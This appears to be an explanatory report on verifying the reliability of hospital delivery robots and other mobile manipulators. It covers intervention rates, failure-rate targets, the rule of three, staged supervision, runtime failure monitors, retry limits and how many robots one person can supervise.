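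Testing steps one at a time is still useful because an arm can repeat a grip thousands of times in a week. But whole deliveries need testing too, since some faults appear only when one step follows another. For example, a box may shift in the drawer during the drive, so a grip that worked at the pharmacy misses it on the ward.

### What a count of deliveries leaves out

The hospital robot Moxi has made more than 1.3 million deliveries in 25 US hospitals and saved staff over 600,000 hours, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business and a supplier to Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics. Those figures work out to about 28 minutes saved per delivery.

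These totals are little evidence of autonomy, because AWS doesn't report how often people intervened. The total would be 1.3 million deliveries whether people had helped with one in 1,000 (1,300 interventions) or one in ten (130,000). It also excludes deliveries that Moxi abandoned, and AWS doesn't say whether it subtracted the time staff spent helping from the hours saved.

In *Moxi reaches milestone of 100,000 autonomous elevator rides in hospitals*, Demaitre (2024) reports a narrower count of 110,000 autonomous lift rides, at a rate of over 20,000 a month. The word "autonomous" should exclude rides on which somebody pressed the button for the robot. But without the number of attempts, we can't tell what share of rides succeeded. Demaitre describes an arm that opens doors and presses lift buttons, so the count is mainly evidence about how well Moxi gets around a hospital, and much less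 about how well it handles medicines.

Diligent began installing the second generation of its Moxi robot in August 2026. According to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), the new robot can resolve more situations on its own. The article gives no intervention rate for either generation, so a buyer can't tell how large the improvement is.

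Totals reported from factories and warehouses also don't show, on their own, how often people stepped in. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, has reported that its robots loaded more than 90,000 parts at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Agility Robotics has reported that its two-legged robot Digit moved more than 100,000 totes at a warehouse in Georgia.

According to Epoch AI, Loki Robotics claims that its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but acknowledges that a remote operator had to steer them in many unusual situations.

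### Long runs in laundries, factories and a shop

Dyna Robotics has published more of the figures a buyer needs. Allinson (2025), in *Dyna Robotics unveils ‘breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI’*, reports that a pair of fixed arms folded more than 700 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, at 60% of human speed and with a success rate above 99.4%. Pierce (2025), in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*, gives the count as more than 850. The arms took each napkin from a stack, folded it four times and placed it in a bin. SiliconANGLE's *Dyna Robotics debuts DYNA-1 foundation model powering robots* (2025) describes the run as an internal test, so the company is the only source for these results.

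A 99.4% success rate means that about five of the 850 napkins went wrong, even though the run could accurately be advertised as free of interventions. If the software didn't flag them, they were silent failures, at a rate of 6 per 1,000, which is three times the invented fleet's rate.

Dyna's commercial work is stronger evidence because customers used the results. Epoch AI reports that Dyna's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed a quality check. The remaining 2,000 or so did little harm because somebody could refold them. But Epoch AI doesn't report how often people intervened, and the robots were fixed arms, which don't have to navigate corridors.

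How reliable Figure's robots appear depends on what counts as a failure. Epoch AI reports that in an earlier one-hour video, a Figure robot sorted packages with about 95% accuracy at a quarter of an average worker's speed. In May 2026, the company broadcast a much longer run from its headquarters. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports the chief executive's claim that the robots sorted more than 30,000 packages by the next morning with "zero failures". But a summary of Business Insider's coverage by goargulaainews (2026) mentions outside experts who saw pauses and occasional errors. Both accounts could be accurate if Figure counted only stoppages as failures. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* notes that the results come from Figure's own broadcast.

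The Chinese maker AGIBOT has published several success rates for its robots at a tablet factory in Nanchang. Its website gives "over 99%" for continuous operation, while a newswire version of its announcement gives "over 99.9%". At the stated top speed of 310 tablets an hour, 99% would mean about three failures an hour and 99.9% about one every three hours. For a later six-day broadcast from the factory, AGIBOT (2026) reports 64,828 tasks and a 99.99% success rate, which implies four to nine failures. It doesn't define success or say how often people intervened.

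AGIBOT also tested its robots in a less orderly place, a Shanghai convenience store, where six of them worked for 24 hours in November 2026. They completed 1,730 tasks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store*, but 683 of these were greetings to customers. Four robots performed adequately. After reaching a full bin, the cleaning robot strayed from its route, left the shop and didn't return to its post. Another robot couldn't keep up with restocking the shelves. The task count doesn't include the failures a shopkeeper would care about, such as tables that nobody cleaned and shelves that stayed empty.

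Xiaomi, which tests humanoid robots in its car factory, has reported success rates and a long run, but from different trials. In July 2026 it said its robots' success rate at loading nuts had risen from 90.2% to 98%, one percentage point below human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The rate for sorting flexible side panels was 90%. All About Industries' *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* points out that Xiaomi didn't say how many cycles it counted, what it treated as an error or whether people had helped. At the 76-second cycle of the March trial, a 98% success rate would still mean about one failure an hour.

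In November, Xiaomi showed two robots sorting panels for a total of 8 hours and 5 minutes. Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce* reports that they stopped twice to recharge, for an unknown length of time, and that a third robot picked up a panel one of them had dropped. Xiaomi didn't say how many parts the robots handled, how often they succeeded or how many times people intervened. The run therefore shows endurance, but a buyer can't tell whether the robots still misplaced one panel in ten.

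None of these records comes from an independent test of a mobile manipulator in a hospital. Even for warehouse picking, the most mature handling task, Epoch AI based its estimate of over 99% and possibly 99.9% reliability on interviews with roboticists. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, sensibly advises buyers to ask for the log of exceptions, which shows how often the robot stops, what it does then and who notices. A hospital should also ask for the number of attempts and the software version, and then run its own trial.

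### Setting the target from the consequences

The success rate a robot needs before it can safely be left alone depends on the task. The invented fleet's 876 silent failures a year would be far more serious if they all involved morphine than if they all involved pillowcases. A target should reflect how severe the harm would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether somebody downstream would notice in time.

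A short formula brings these together:

r = H ÷ (N × u)

Here r is the highest tolerable silent failure rate, H is the number of harmful errors the hospital will accept per year, N is the number of deliveries per year, and u is the share of silent failures that nobody catches in time. H depends on how severe and reversible the errors are, and u depends on the people downstream.

Suppose 60% of the fleet's 438,000 yearly deliveries are linen, 5% are laboratory samples and 1% are controlled drugs such as morphine, which hospitals must account for dose by dose. The tolerances below are also invented, and at a real site the pharmacists, laboratory staff and engineers would need to set them. The last row is for a factory robot that loads 75,000 parts a year into a machine tool.

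| Load | Harm from a silent failure | Can staff reverse it? | Who would notice? | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linen | About ten minutes of work | Yes | Whoever makes the bed | 1 in 100 |
| Laboratory sample | A delayed or wrong result | Sometimes, by taking another | The laboratory, if the sample is missing but perhaps not if it got warm | 1 in 2,190 |
| Controlled drug | Missed pain relief, theft or a wrong dose | Only before a patient receives it | A nurse who counts it on arrival | 1 in 4,380 |
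| Machine part | A broken tool or spindle | No | A sensor, if it checks the part before cutting starts | 1 in 750 |

For linen, the hospital can set the target from staff time alone. If one delivery in 100 went wrong, staff would spend 438 hours a year putting the failed deliveries right. If each linen delivery saves a five-minute walk, the robots save 21,900 hours a year, so fixing the failures would use only 2% of that time.

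The target for samples assumes that the hospital accepts two uncaught errors a year and that a scan on arrival catches four in five errors. Staff can usually draw blood again, though this means another needle and a delay, but they may not be able to repeat a biopsy. Irreplaceable samples need a stricter target or a human porter.

For controlled drugs, the hospital accepts one uncaught error in ten years. If a nurse's count catches 90% of errors, the robot can fail silently once in 4,380 deliveries. Without the count, the limit would be one in 43,800. The sensor in the machine tool makes a larger difference. If the factory accepts one crash a year and the sensor catches 99% of badly seated parts, the robot may misload one part in 750. Without the sensor, the limit would be one in 75,000.

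At 2 silent failures per 1,000, or 1 in 500, the fleet easily meets the target for linen but misses the targets for samples and drugs. The hospital could therefore let the robot deliver linen unsupervised but require a person at the handover of drugs such as morphine. Adding a later check will often be cheaper than making the robot ten times more reliable, and the check is nearly always easier to verify.

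### The rule of three

Verifying a low failure rate takes a surprisingly large number of clean deliveries. If the true silent failure rate is p and deliveries are independent, the chance of seeing no silent failure in n checked deliveries is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 1 in 1,000. After 100 deliveries, the chance of a clean record is still 90%, so a clean record means very little. After 3,000 it is about 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

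p = 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if staff check 3,000 deliveries and find no silent failures, they can claim with 95% confidence that the silent failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. With 30,000 clean deliveries, that limit falls to 1 in 10,000. A robot whose rate was at or above the limit would produce such a clean record no more than 5% of the time. A robot with a clean record may still fail silently.

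The rule can also be used to estimate upper limits on error rates from the makers' long runs. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports 2,283 tasks without an error at the Nanchang factory. If that count is right, it supports an error rate below 1.3 per 1,000 for that task on that line. Figure's 30,000 packages would support a rate below 1 in 10,000 only if somebody checked every package and found nothing wrong.

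Under this rule, confirming the hospital's linen target takes 300 failure-free deliveries, which the fleet makes in less than a day. The sample target takes 6,570, or about 110 days at 60 samples a day. The drug target takes 13,140, or three years at 12 deliveries a day. Without the nurse's count, confirming the drug target would take 30 years, so no trial of reasonable length could justify letting this fleet deliver controlled drugs with nobody checking them on arrival.

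A trial that finds a failure is still useful, but it has to run longer. To claim a silent failure rate below 1 in 1,000, staff need about 3,000 deliveries with no silent failures, about 4,750 with one, or about 6,300 with two. They shouldn't restart the count after each failure until they get a clean run, because a robot with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of passing a single 3,000-delivery test but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Restarting is fair only if engineers have found and fixed the cause, since the site is then testing a changed robot.

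Good robots can also fail the test. A robot with a true silent failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of at least one silent failure in 3,000 deliveries. Managers should decide in advance how they will respond to a single failure, because they will face strong pressure to explain it away once a launch date is near.

The calculation is also correct only if inspectors find every failure. If they miss one failure in five, the hospital needs 3,750 checks to support the same claim as 3,000 checks that missed nothing.

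### When deliveries aren't independent

The rule of three assumes that each delivery is independent of the others, but deliveries by ten robots with identical software in the same corridors are not. If one robot can't handle a new type of locker, the other nine probably can't either, and a test that doesn't include that type of locker won't reveal the problem, even after thousands of deliveries.

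The fleet can make 3,000 deliveries in two and a half days. Such a test might include no weekend, no broken lift, no change of supplier and no night nurse who uses the lockers differently. Statisticians allow for this kind of clustering with an effective sample size:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of deliveries in each cluster, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. The fleet's 3,000 test deliveries came from 25 robot-days of 120 deliveries each. If ρ is only 0.05, they carry about as much information as 432 independent deliveries, so the rule of three supports a rate below about 7 per 1,000 rather than 1 per 1,000. The correction is rough, and a new site won't know ρ beforehand, but it shows why a slow test across many days and wards is better than a fast one.

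Results also don't carry over from one kind of load to another. Epoch AI cites a 95% success rate for Physical Intelligence's robots at folding T-shirts and shorts, but only 75% for harder items such as jeans. In a random set of 3,000 hospital deliveries, only about 30 would be controlled drugs. Thirty deliveries without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10%, which isn't strict enough for morphine. The hospital needs to count deliveries separately for each kind of load and set a target for each.

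### Releasing the robot in stages

A hospital can collect this evidence while the robots do useful work if it withdraws supervision in stages. It should go through the stages separately for each kind of load. Engineers need to verify the safety functions before the first stage, because no number of successful deliveries can show that the robot will stop for a child.

| Stage | What people do | When to move on | When to move back |
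|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | Somebody follows the robot, can stop it and checks every result | After 300 deliveries without a silent failure, and a call for help after each of 30 planted faults | Halt the trial after any contact with a person |
| On call | A named person answers calls, and recipients check every result | After enough clean deliveries to meet the target for that load, with a steady intervention rate for a month | After a silent failure that could have harmed a patient, or a week with twice the usual calls |
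| Sampled | A named person still answers calls, and inspectors check a sample | Stay here | After too many failures in a month's sample, or any serious one |

Watching 300 deliveries takes about 50 robot-hours. The observer records help that the robots didn't ask for and near misses that don't show up in the result. But at the fleet's usual rate, 300 deliveries would bring only about nine calls for help, too few to show whether the robots call when they should. Staff should therefore plant 30 faults, for example by locking the locker, removing the box or swapping a label. If the robots report all 30, the rule of three suggests that they miss fewer than one in ten faults of those kinds.

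In the on-call stage, the easiest check is usually one by the recipient. A nurse can scan a box as she takes it out of the locker, which adds a few seconds and gives the hospital a record that doesn't depend on the robot. Linen can leave this stage almost at once, but controlled drugs would stay in it for at least three years, so in practice the nurse's count becomes permanent. At 12 controlled-drug deliveries a day, this adds little work.

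Sampled checking mainly shows whether performance has got worse. If staff inspect 60 random deliveries a day, they check 1,800 in a 30-day month and should find about 3.6 silent failures at the usual rate. At that rate, they would find eight or more in only about 3% of months, so eight is a reasonable trigger for returning to full checks. But a month's sample would have only a 43% chance of reaching the trigger if the failure rate doubled, and an 84% chance if it tripled. A sample of this size therefore detects a sharp drop in performance within a month or two but can easily miss a gradual decline.

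Random sampling is also a poor way to protect rare, dangerous deliveries. At a silent failure rate of 2 per 1,000, about nine controlled-drug deliveries would fail unnoticed each year. Inspecting a random one in 20 deliveries would miss all of these failures in roughly two years out of three. The hospital would do better to inspect all 12 controlled-drug deliveries each day and use the other 48 of its 60 daily inspections for a random sample of everything else.

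### Retesting after a change

Test results apply only to the robot, software and building tested, and new software can change them a lot. At a customer's site for which Dyna Robotics' system had no specific training, the newer version of its software passed the quality check 87% of the time and the older version 46%. An update could also make results worse, and staff who tracked only completed tasks might not notice.

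Frequent software updates make older evidence less useful. AWS describes a continuous cycle in which data from Moxi's hospital deliveries are used to improve the software, which then goes back to the robots. This is a good way to improve a fleet, but it means that the robots made many of the 1.3 million deliveries with software they no longer run. A hospital should require its supplier to announce each update, explain what it changes, and let the site postpone it or return to the previous version.

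The amount of retesting should depend on what has changed. A new neural network for the arm can affect every grip, so the count for each load should start again. The hospital can install it on one robot first and watch that robot while the other nine keep the old version. One robot makes 120 deliveries a day, so it needs two and a half days to complete 300 and 25 days to complete 3,000. Correcting the wording on a touchscreen doesn't require testing the arm, but somebody should check that orders still reach the right ward.

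Changes to the building need the same treatment, and they are easier to overlook because no supplier announces them. A ward manager who moves a medicine locker, buys boxes with shinier labels or puts a linen trolley in the robot's usual parking place may not know that the robots' test results depended on the old arrangement. The facilities team should tell whoever runs the fleet before any such change. After a locker is moved, staff can watch the first deliveries to that ward and check the next 300 on arrival, while the rest of the hospital continues with sampled checks. If all 300 succeed, that rules out a failure rate above 1 in 100, which is enough for linen. Samples and drugs for that ward would stay under full checks until they had met their own targets again.

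## How a robot notices failure and asks for help

Under on-call supervision, a person comes only if the robot's software detects that something has gone wrong. The software that does this, called a runtime monitor, checks the robot's sensors, actions or results during a task and flags probable failures. The simplest monitor is a timer. More complex ones read signals inside the neural network that moves the arm, or use another network to evaluate pictures of the result. Each misses failures that another would catch, so a robot working alone usually needs several.

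### Timers and progress checks

A timeout raises an alarm when a task takes too long. The invented fleet's deliveries take ten minutes on average, so a robot might call for help after 15. A timeout needs no training data and works even when nobody predicted the cause of the delay, such as a bed parked across the corridor. But it reacts late, and it misses failures that don't delay the robot. If the arm lets go too early and the antibiotics slide down behind the locker, as in the earlier example, the robot still finishes in its usual ten minutes.

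A progress check can react sooner. While the robot drives, software can test whether it has got closer to the ward in the last minute. Progress is harder to measure for an arm. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested a check that counted how long a simulated gripper had gone without moving more than a centimetre. With one vision-language-action model, it flagged 88% of failed runs, but on average only after 133 of the 220 time steps allowed. It also flagged 7% of the runs that would have succeeded. A gripper may trigger the check by holding still to line up a careful grip. One that keeps snatching at a box out of its reach will appear to be making progress because it is still moving.

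### Weight, grip and scans

Sensors can confirm many steps by measuring the physical result. The current in a gripper's motor rises when the fingers press on something, so software can tell a full gripper from an empty one. *ANCHOR* describes a four-legged robot with an arm. Its software records a successful grasp only when the current shows a closed, loaded grip and a camera shows the object in the gripper. A sudden drop in current during movement suggests that the object has slipped.

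The current shows that the robot is holding something, but not what. A barcode scan in the pharmacy identifies the box, but not where it ends up. A scale under the locker's shelf would have shown that the box that fell behind it was missing, because the weight on the shelf wouldn't have changed. But the scale wouldn't detect the wrong medicine in a box of the same weight.

An RFID reader detects tags by radio, so they don't have to face it. But the reader may also detect a tag just outside the locker and count the tagged box as delivered. Liquids and metal can interfere with the signal, which is a drawback for infusion bags.

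A scale and a barcode reader in the locker would together confirm that the right box is on the shelf. This is probably the best protection a hospital can buy for packaged goods delivered to fixed lockers, because it checks the delivery itself and works the same way regardless of the software controlling the arm. It won't detect a cracked vial inside an intact box or medicine that got warm on the way.

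### Signals from the robot's own software

Nobody can install a scale everywhere a robot might put something down, so researchers have looked for signs of trouble in the neural network that controls the arm. This kind of network typically plans a short series of movements and plans again after the robot has carried out the first few, so each new plan overlaps with the unused part of the last one. Large differences between the overlapping parts suggest that the robot is behaving erratically.

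*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor built on this idea. It adds up the differences during a task and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold the researchers set from successful runs. A robot can also do the wrong thing smoothly, so Sentinel has a second detector. It uses a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, to assess from video whether the robot is making progress.

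The researchers tested Sentinel on a mobile manipulator that pushed a chair, using ten successful and ten failed runs. The consistency check caught eight of the failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. In simulated tasks where the robots mostly failed while moving smoothly, the consistency check caught only 44% of failures, but the pair caught 93%. These early results are good evidence that the two detectors complement each other, but ten real failures are too few to show how reliable the pair is.

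Other detectors look for unfamiliar situations. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which is trained only on successful runs, so a site doesn't have to collect examples of failure. Its best versions averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing scores 50%.

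*SAFE* (2025) trained a small network on both failed and successful runs to compute a failure score from the internal signals of a vision-language-action model. In simulation, the best versions scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 82% of the time on tasks seen in training and 78% of the time on new tasks. The small drop is encouraging because a hospital robot will keep encountering objects that its developers never tested.

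*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a check for inconsistent plans with one for unfamiliar internal signals. Together, the checks added 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step, so they can run throughout a task. The researchers tested the pair with two models on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each combination. Neither check alone did well on every task, but the pair was among the best three methods on nearly all of them. Its scores still ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, where 1.00 means perfect separation of failed runs from successful ones.

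Seligmann and colleagues warn that their monitor can miss a robot that stops confidently or ignores its instructions. The second weakness matters because, in the tests described earlier, vision-language-action models often followed the scene more than the instruction. If the arm takes the wrong infusion bag in a smooth, familiar movement, neither check would flag the mistake. Seligmann and colleagues also say that nobody should rely on these predictions alone for safety around people.

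These monitors can also make the opposite mistake and treat anything new as a failure. *RAFAIL* (2026) identifies this as the central difficulty, since a monitor has to determine whether a deviation affects the task. Its detector therefore tracks only the relationships that matter for the job, such as the gripper's position relative to the box and the box's position relative to the shelf. A new poster beside the locker should not be flagged as a failure.

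### Judging the result from pictures

A vision-language model can also compare pictures of the finished job with the order. In principle, this would catch a wrong bag that arrives smoothly and on time, even without a barcode reader. Catching the box behind the locker would depend mainly on the camera photographing the empty shelf before the door closes.

These judges are less reliable than their fluent explanations suggest. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best reached an average balanced accuracy of 77%. The models did well when success depended on an object visibly moving, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts. A hospital could reasonably use one to check that a tray is on a counter, but not that a connector is fully seated.

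When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to classify attempts as successful. For a monitor, this error is worse than a false alarm because the failure goes unreported. Longer reasoning didn't reduce the bias, but cropping the picture to the area that determined the outcome raised the best model's balanced accuracy by about two percentage points.

Special training seems to help mainly on familiar robots. FailBench could compare five specialist judges with the general-purpose models they were trained from, and all five did worse. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a judge that reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings of one model of robot arm. It ranked a successful run above a failed one 99.3% of the time on that arm, but 89.0% of the time on recordings from other laboratories and robots, where the general-purpose model Chen started from scored 90.0%. A supplier's accuracy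 figure is therefore useful only if it comes from the robot and cameras that the hospital will use.

### Recall, precision and the alarm threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the robot calls for help. Suppose that 22 of the invented fleet's 30 calls for help per 1,000 deliveries report real failures and 8 are false alarms, while 2 more failures stay silent. Recall is the share of failures that the robots report:

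22 ÷ (22 + 2) = 92%

Precision is the share of calls that report a real failure:

22 ÷ 30 = 73%

A false alarm still takes somebody's time, because the robot has stopped and a person must release it. Each day, the fleet sends about 26 calls for real failures and 10 for false alarms.

With a stricter threshold, the robot needs a higher score before it calls for help. This usually removes false alarms, but it also stops the robot from calling about failures that look only mildly unusual. The other rows in this table are invented to show the pattern.

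| Threshold | Failures reported per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Silent failures per 1,000 | Recall | Precision | Calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 23 | 25 | 1 | 96% | 48% | 58 |
| Current | 22 | 8 | 2 | 92% | 73% | 36 |
| Stricter | 19 | 3 | 5 | 79% | 86% | 26 |

The stricter setting spares the staff about ten calls a day, but silent failures rise from 2.4 to 6 a day.

The looser setting catches one more failure per 1,000 deliveries but also raises 17 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes five minutes to clear, the hospital spends 85 minutes for every silent failure it prevents. That makes no sense for linen, where a failure creates about ten minutes of work, but it could for a controlled drug. The threshold should therefore depend on the load, and the fleet manager can set it because it already has a record of what each robot is carrying.

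Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derived a formula for the highest false-alarm rate at which acting on alarms still saves more than it costs. In simplified form it is

f = p ÷ (1 − p) × d × S ÷ K

Here p is the share of tasks that fail, d is recall, S is what catching a failure saves, and K is the loss from a false alarm. In the simulations, an alarm made the robot stop and start again. Even a detector that caught every failure would be worth using only if it interrupted no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. The limit for the progress check described above was 1.0%, but it interrupted 7.25%. A plain timer that stopped every run at step 168 caused a much smaller loss than that check.

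These limits are so low because the simulated robots stopped at a time limit anyway and the calculation treated every failure as known by then, so catching one early saved only some time. For the invented fleet, S can be far larger, since an alarm may prevent a missed dose. With 22 failures caught for every 8 false alarms, its monitor is worth using if the benefit of catching a failure is at least 36% of the harm from a false alarm, which should be easy to achieve for medicines.

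### From the laboratory to the ward

Failures are much rarer in the invented fleet than in most tests of monitors. In the fleet, 24 in 1,000 deliveries go wrong, whereas half of Sentinel's chair-pushing runs and 54% of FailBench's recordings were failures. Suppose a monitor catches 74% of failures and raises no alarm on 74% of successful deliveries, which would match FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy on real robots. Over 1,000 deliveries, it would catch 18 of the 24 failures and raise 254 false alarms. Staff would get more than 300 calls a day, and about one in 15 would be for a real failure.

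The alarm threshold may not carry over either. Developers often set it by conformal prediction, a statistical method they can also use to decide when a robot should ask about an unclear order. They record the scores from successful runs and choose a threshold that at most, say, 5% of similar successful runs would exceed. This limits false alarms but not missed failures. As with unclear orders, the limit holds only while new cases resemble the recorded ones.

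Xu and colleagues changed the conditions in two of their tests on real robots. In one, they crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it. In the other, they supplied a green towel instead of a white or grey one. Some detectors, using thresholds set under familiar conditions, then flagged nearly every successful run. In simulation, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that a detector modelled on the one in *SAFE* flagged 26.5% of successful runs instead of the intended 5%.

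None of these experiments tested a monitor over months of routine deliveries, so staff at each site have to measure recall themselves, starting with the planted faults described earlier and continuing with random inspections. In a month, the invented fleet makes 36,000 deliveries and reports about 792 real failures. If staff inspect one delivery in 20 and find four silent failures, the best estimate is 80 silent failures in total, which puts recall at 91%.

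But four is a small count, so the true number of silent failures could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 205, and recall anywhere from 79% to 97%. Six months at the same rate would narrow the range for recall to about 87% to 94%. A supplier who promises 99% recall should be able to show how many inspections support that figure.

### When to try again

A robot that detects a failed grip can often correct it without help. *Closed-Loop Open-Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation with GPT-4V* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a mobile manipulator that compared wrist-camera pictures from before and after each action. It recovered from 17 of 24 failed grasps but only 3 of 6 failed placements. The researchers criticise systems that simply repeat the failed action, because the cause may lie in an earlier step. For example, if the robot has parked on the wrong side of a table, repeating the grasp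 won't bring the cup within reach.

Their robot therefore tries a different grip first, then searches the area again, and finally drives to another position. *ANCHOR* uses a similar sequence, and its software makes a new plan after a fixed number of local retries. In 60 trials in a laboratory and a home office, its robot had to find, fetch and put down everyday objects. It succeeded in 71.7% of the trials, compared with 53.3% for a simpler system that attempted each grasp only once. Without the recovery steps, its success rate fell to 55.0%.

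The benefit was greatest when the researchers disturbed the task, for example by moving the object after the robot had arrived. Success in those 20 trials rose from 25% to 55%. Across all trials, the robot recovered from 20 of the 28 problems it detected. These gains are useful, but the robot still failed in more than a quarter of its trials, so it is far from ready to handle medicines unsupervised.

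Trying to recover can also make matters worse. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured this by saving a simulated robot's state every few steps and replaying the task from each saved point. In some replays the robot carried on, and in others it first ran a fixed routine of freezing, letting go of anything it was holding and pulling back. The researchers counted a failed run as recoverable if, at some point, either response had at least a 50% chance of success.

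With one model, 14 of 66 failed runs were recoverable when the robot carried on, and 33 were recoverable when it used the fixed routine. But when the researchers weakened the same model by adding noise to its movements, the routine reduced the number of recoverable runs from 51 of 87 to 41. In the 14 runs that could recover without the routine, the last good opportunity typically came at step 44 of 220, long before the progress check usually raised an alarm.

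If the box of antibiotics is half off the shelf, a second reach may push it over the edge. If the gripper has already dented the box, squeezing harder may break the vials. After a false alarm, the robot may pull a correctly delivered box back out or fetch a second one.

A simple calculation can set the limit on retries. Suppose a second attempt has a 70% chance of working and saving a five-minute call for help, for an average saving of 3.5 minutes. If it also has a 2% chance of breaking vials that take two hours to replace, the average loss is 2.4 minutes, so the robot should retry. If that attempt fails, the next might have only a 30% chance of working. The average saving falls to 1.5 minutes while the average loss stays at 2.4, so the robot should call for help.

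The robot should stop without retrying even once if the object is out of view, something has spilled or broken, the arm meets unexpected resistance, or the deadline leaves only enough time for a person to do the job. It should also log successful retries, because a locker door that needs two attempts every morning will probably need a porter's help before long.

### What a usable call contains

If a robot sends only "Robot 7: error", somebody has to find it and work out what happened. A good request for help lets the person decide what to do from the message alone. For the box behind the locker, the message might contain the following.

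| Part of the call | Example |
|---|---|
| Place and load | Robot 7 at the medicine locker on 4 East, with antibiotics for the 14:00 dose |
| Problem | The arm released the box, but the shelf's scale shows no added weight |
| Pictures | The shelf before and after, and a close-up of the gap behind the locker |
| Already tried | A search with the wrist camera; no second attempt, because the box is out of view |
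| Help needed | Somebody on the ward to look behind the locker |
| If nobody answers | At 13:35 the call goes to the nurse in charge, and the pharmacy prepares a replacement |

The robot should send its evidence when it reports a problem, because the monitor's diagnosis may be wrong. For example, it should report "no added weight", which a nurse can check, and not just the conclusion "delivery failed". It should also include a close-up, because if cropping a picture helps a vision-language model judge the result, it will probably help a busy person with a small screen.

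The hospital should set the time limit by working backwards from when a delay would cause harm. If the box is needed by 14:00 and the pharmacy takes 20 minutes to prepare and deliver another, somebody must start by 13:40, so a limit of 13:35 leaves five minutes to spare. A linen delivery could wait an hour before the robot called anyone else. How quickly people can answer depends on staffing at the support desk.

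If nobody answers a call for help, the robot must stay stopped, and the call should go to the next person on the list. Whoever answers should record with one tap whether the alarm was real, so that the hospital can calculate what share of alarms are real and adjust the alarm threshold.

### Waiting for an answer

A robot that has called for help can block people while it waits, so if it can drive safely, it should go to a waiting place that staff have marked on its map. These places should be clear of fire doors, lift entrances, emergency equipment and the turning space for beds. If the robot has dropped something, it may instead have to stay close enough to warn people about broken glass, provided it doesn't block an escape route.

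Before it waits for help, the robot should lower its arm and put the load in a drawer or on its own tray if it can do so without another risky movement. If it can't, the gripper has to keep its hold even when the power fails, for example with a spring or brake. Medicines should stay locked up, and the software should keep timing anything that must stay cold. When the permitted time runs out, the robot should send a request to replace the load instead of a request to be freed.

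Sometimes the problem disappears while the robot waits. If a porter moves the bed blocking the corridor, the robot can withdraw its call and drive on. But after a failed grip or placement, it should wait for a person even if the camera picture now looks normal, because somebody may have moved the load without telling anyone.

A network failure is more serious because the robot can't call for help. Each robot should send the fleet manager a short signal every few seconds, and the fleet manager should raise an alarm when the signals stop. The alarm should include the robot's last known position and its load. Signals often drop out in lifts, so the fleet manager must wait longer than a normal lift ride, perhaps two minutes, before raising the alarm. Otherwise the support desk will get false alarms on many trips between floors.

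Without a connection, the robot also loses any monitor that runs on a distant computer. Sentinel's vision-language model ran in the cloud and took 14 seconds on average to respond. Timers, grip sensors and the safety functions that stop the robot for people therefore have to work on board. If the connection fails while a remote operator is steering, the robot should stop at once.

If the network fails, a robot driving by itself can continue to the nearest waiting place, but it shouldn't enter a lift or begin a new handling step. Once it has stopped, it can show a light and a message with a telephone number. Authorised staff also need a way to open the drawer without the network, such as a physical key. Otherwise, a patient's medicine could stay locked inside a working robot during the outage.

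When the connection returns, the robot should check with the fleet manager that the order is still open before resuming the delivery. If it isn't, the robot should return the load to the pharmacy. The pharmacy may already have sent a replacement, and a second box of antibiotics in the locker could lead to a double dose.

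## How many robots one person can look after

Each robot needs help only now and then, so one person can look after several. Roboticists use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can keep working. The usual formula for fan-out relies on averages, and for a hospital it gives a number that is much too high, because robots often need help at the same time and some must wait until the person is free.

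### The fan-out formula

The formula combines neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time, as Crandall et al. define it, is the average time a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is the average time the person must then spend getting the robot working well again.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for 15 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help. During those 15 minutes the person can help three other robots, so the fan-out is four.

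Olsen and Goodrich reached the same result from the share of a person's time that one robot takes. In this example it is 5 minutes in every 20, or a quarter, so four robots take all of the person's time. They warned that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember what every robot is doing. Crandall et al. treat the result as an upper limit that applies only to identical robots that work independently.

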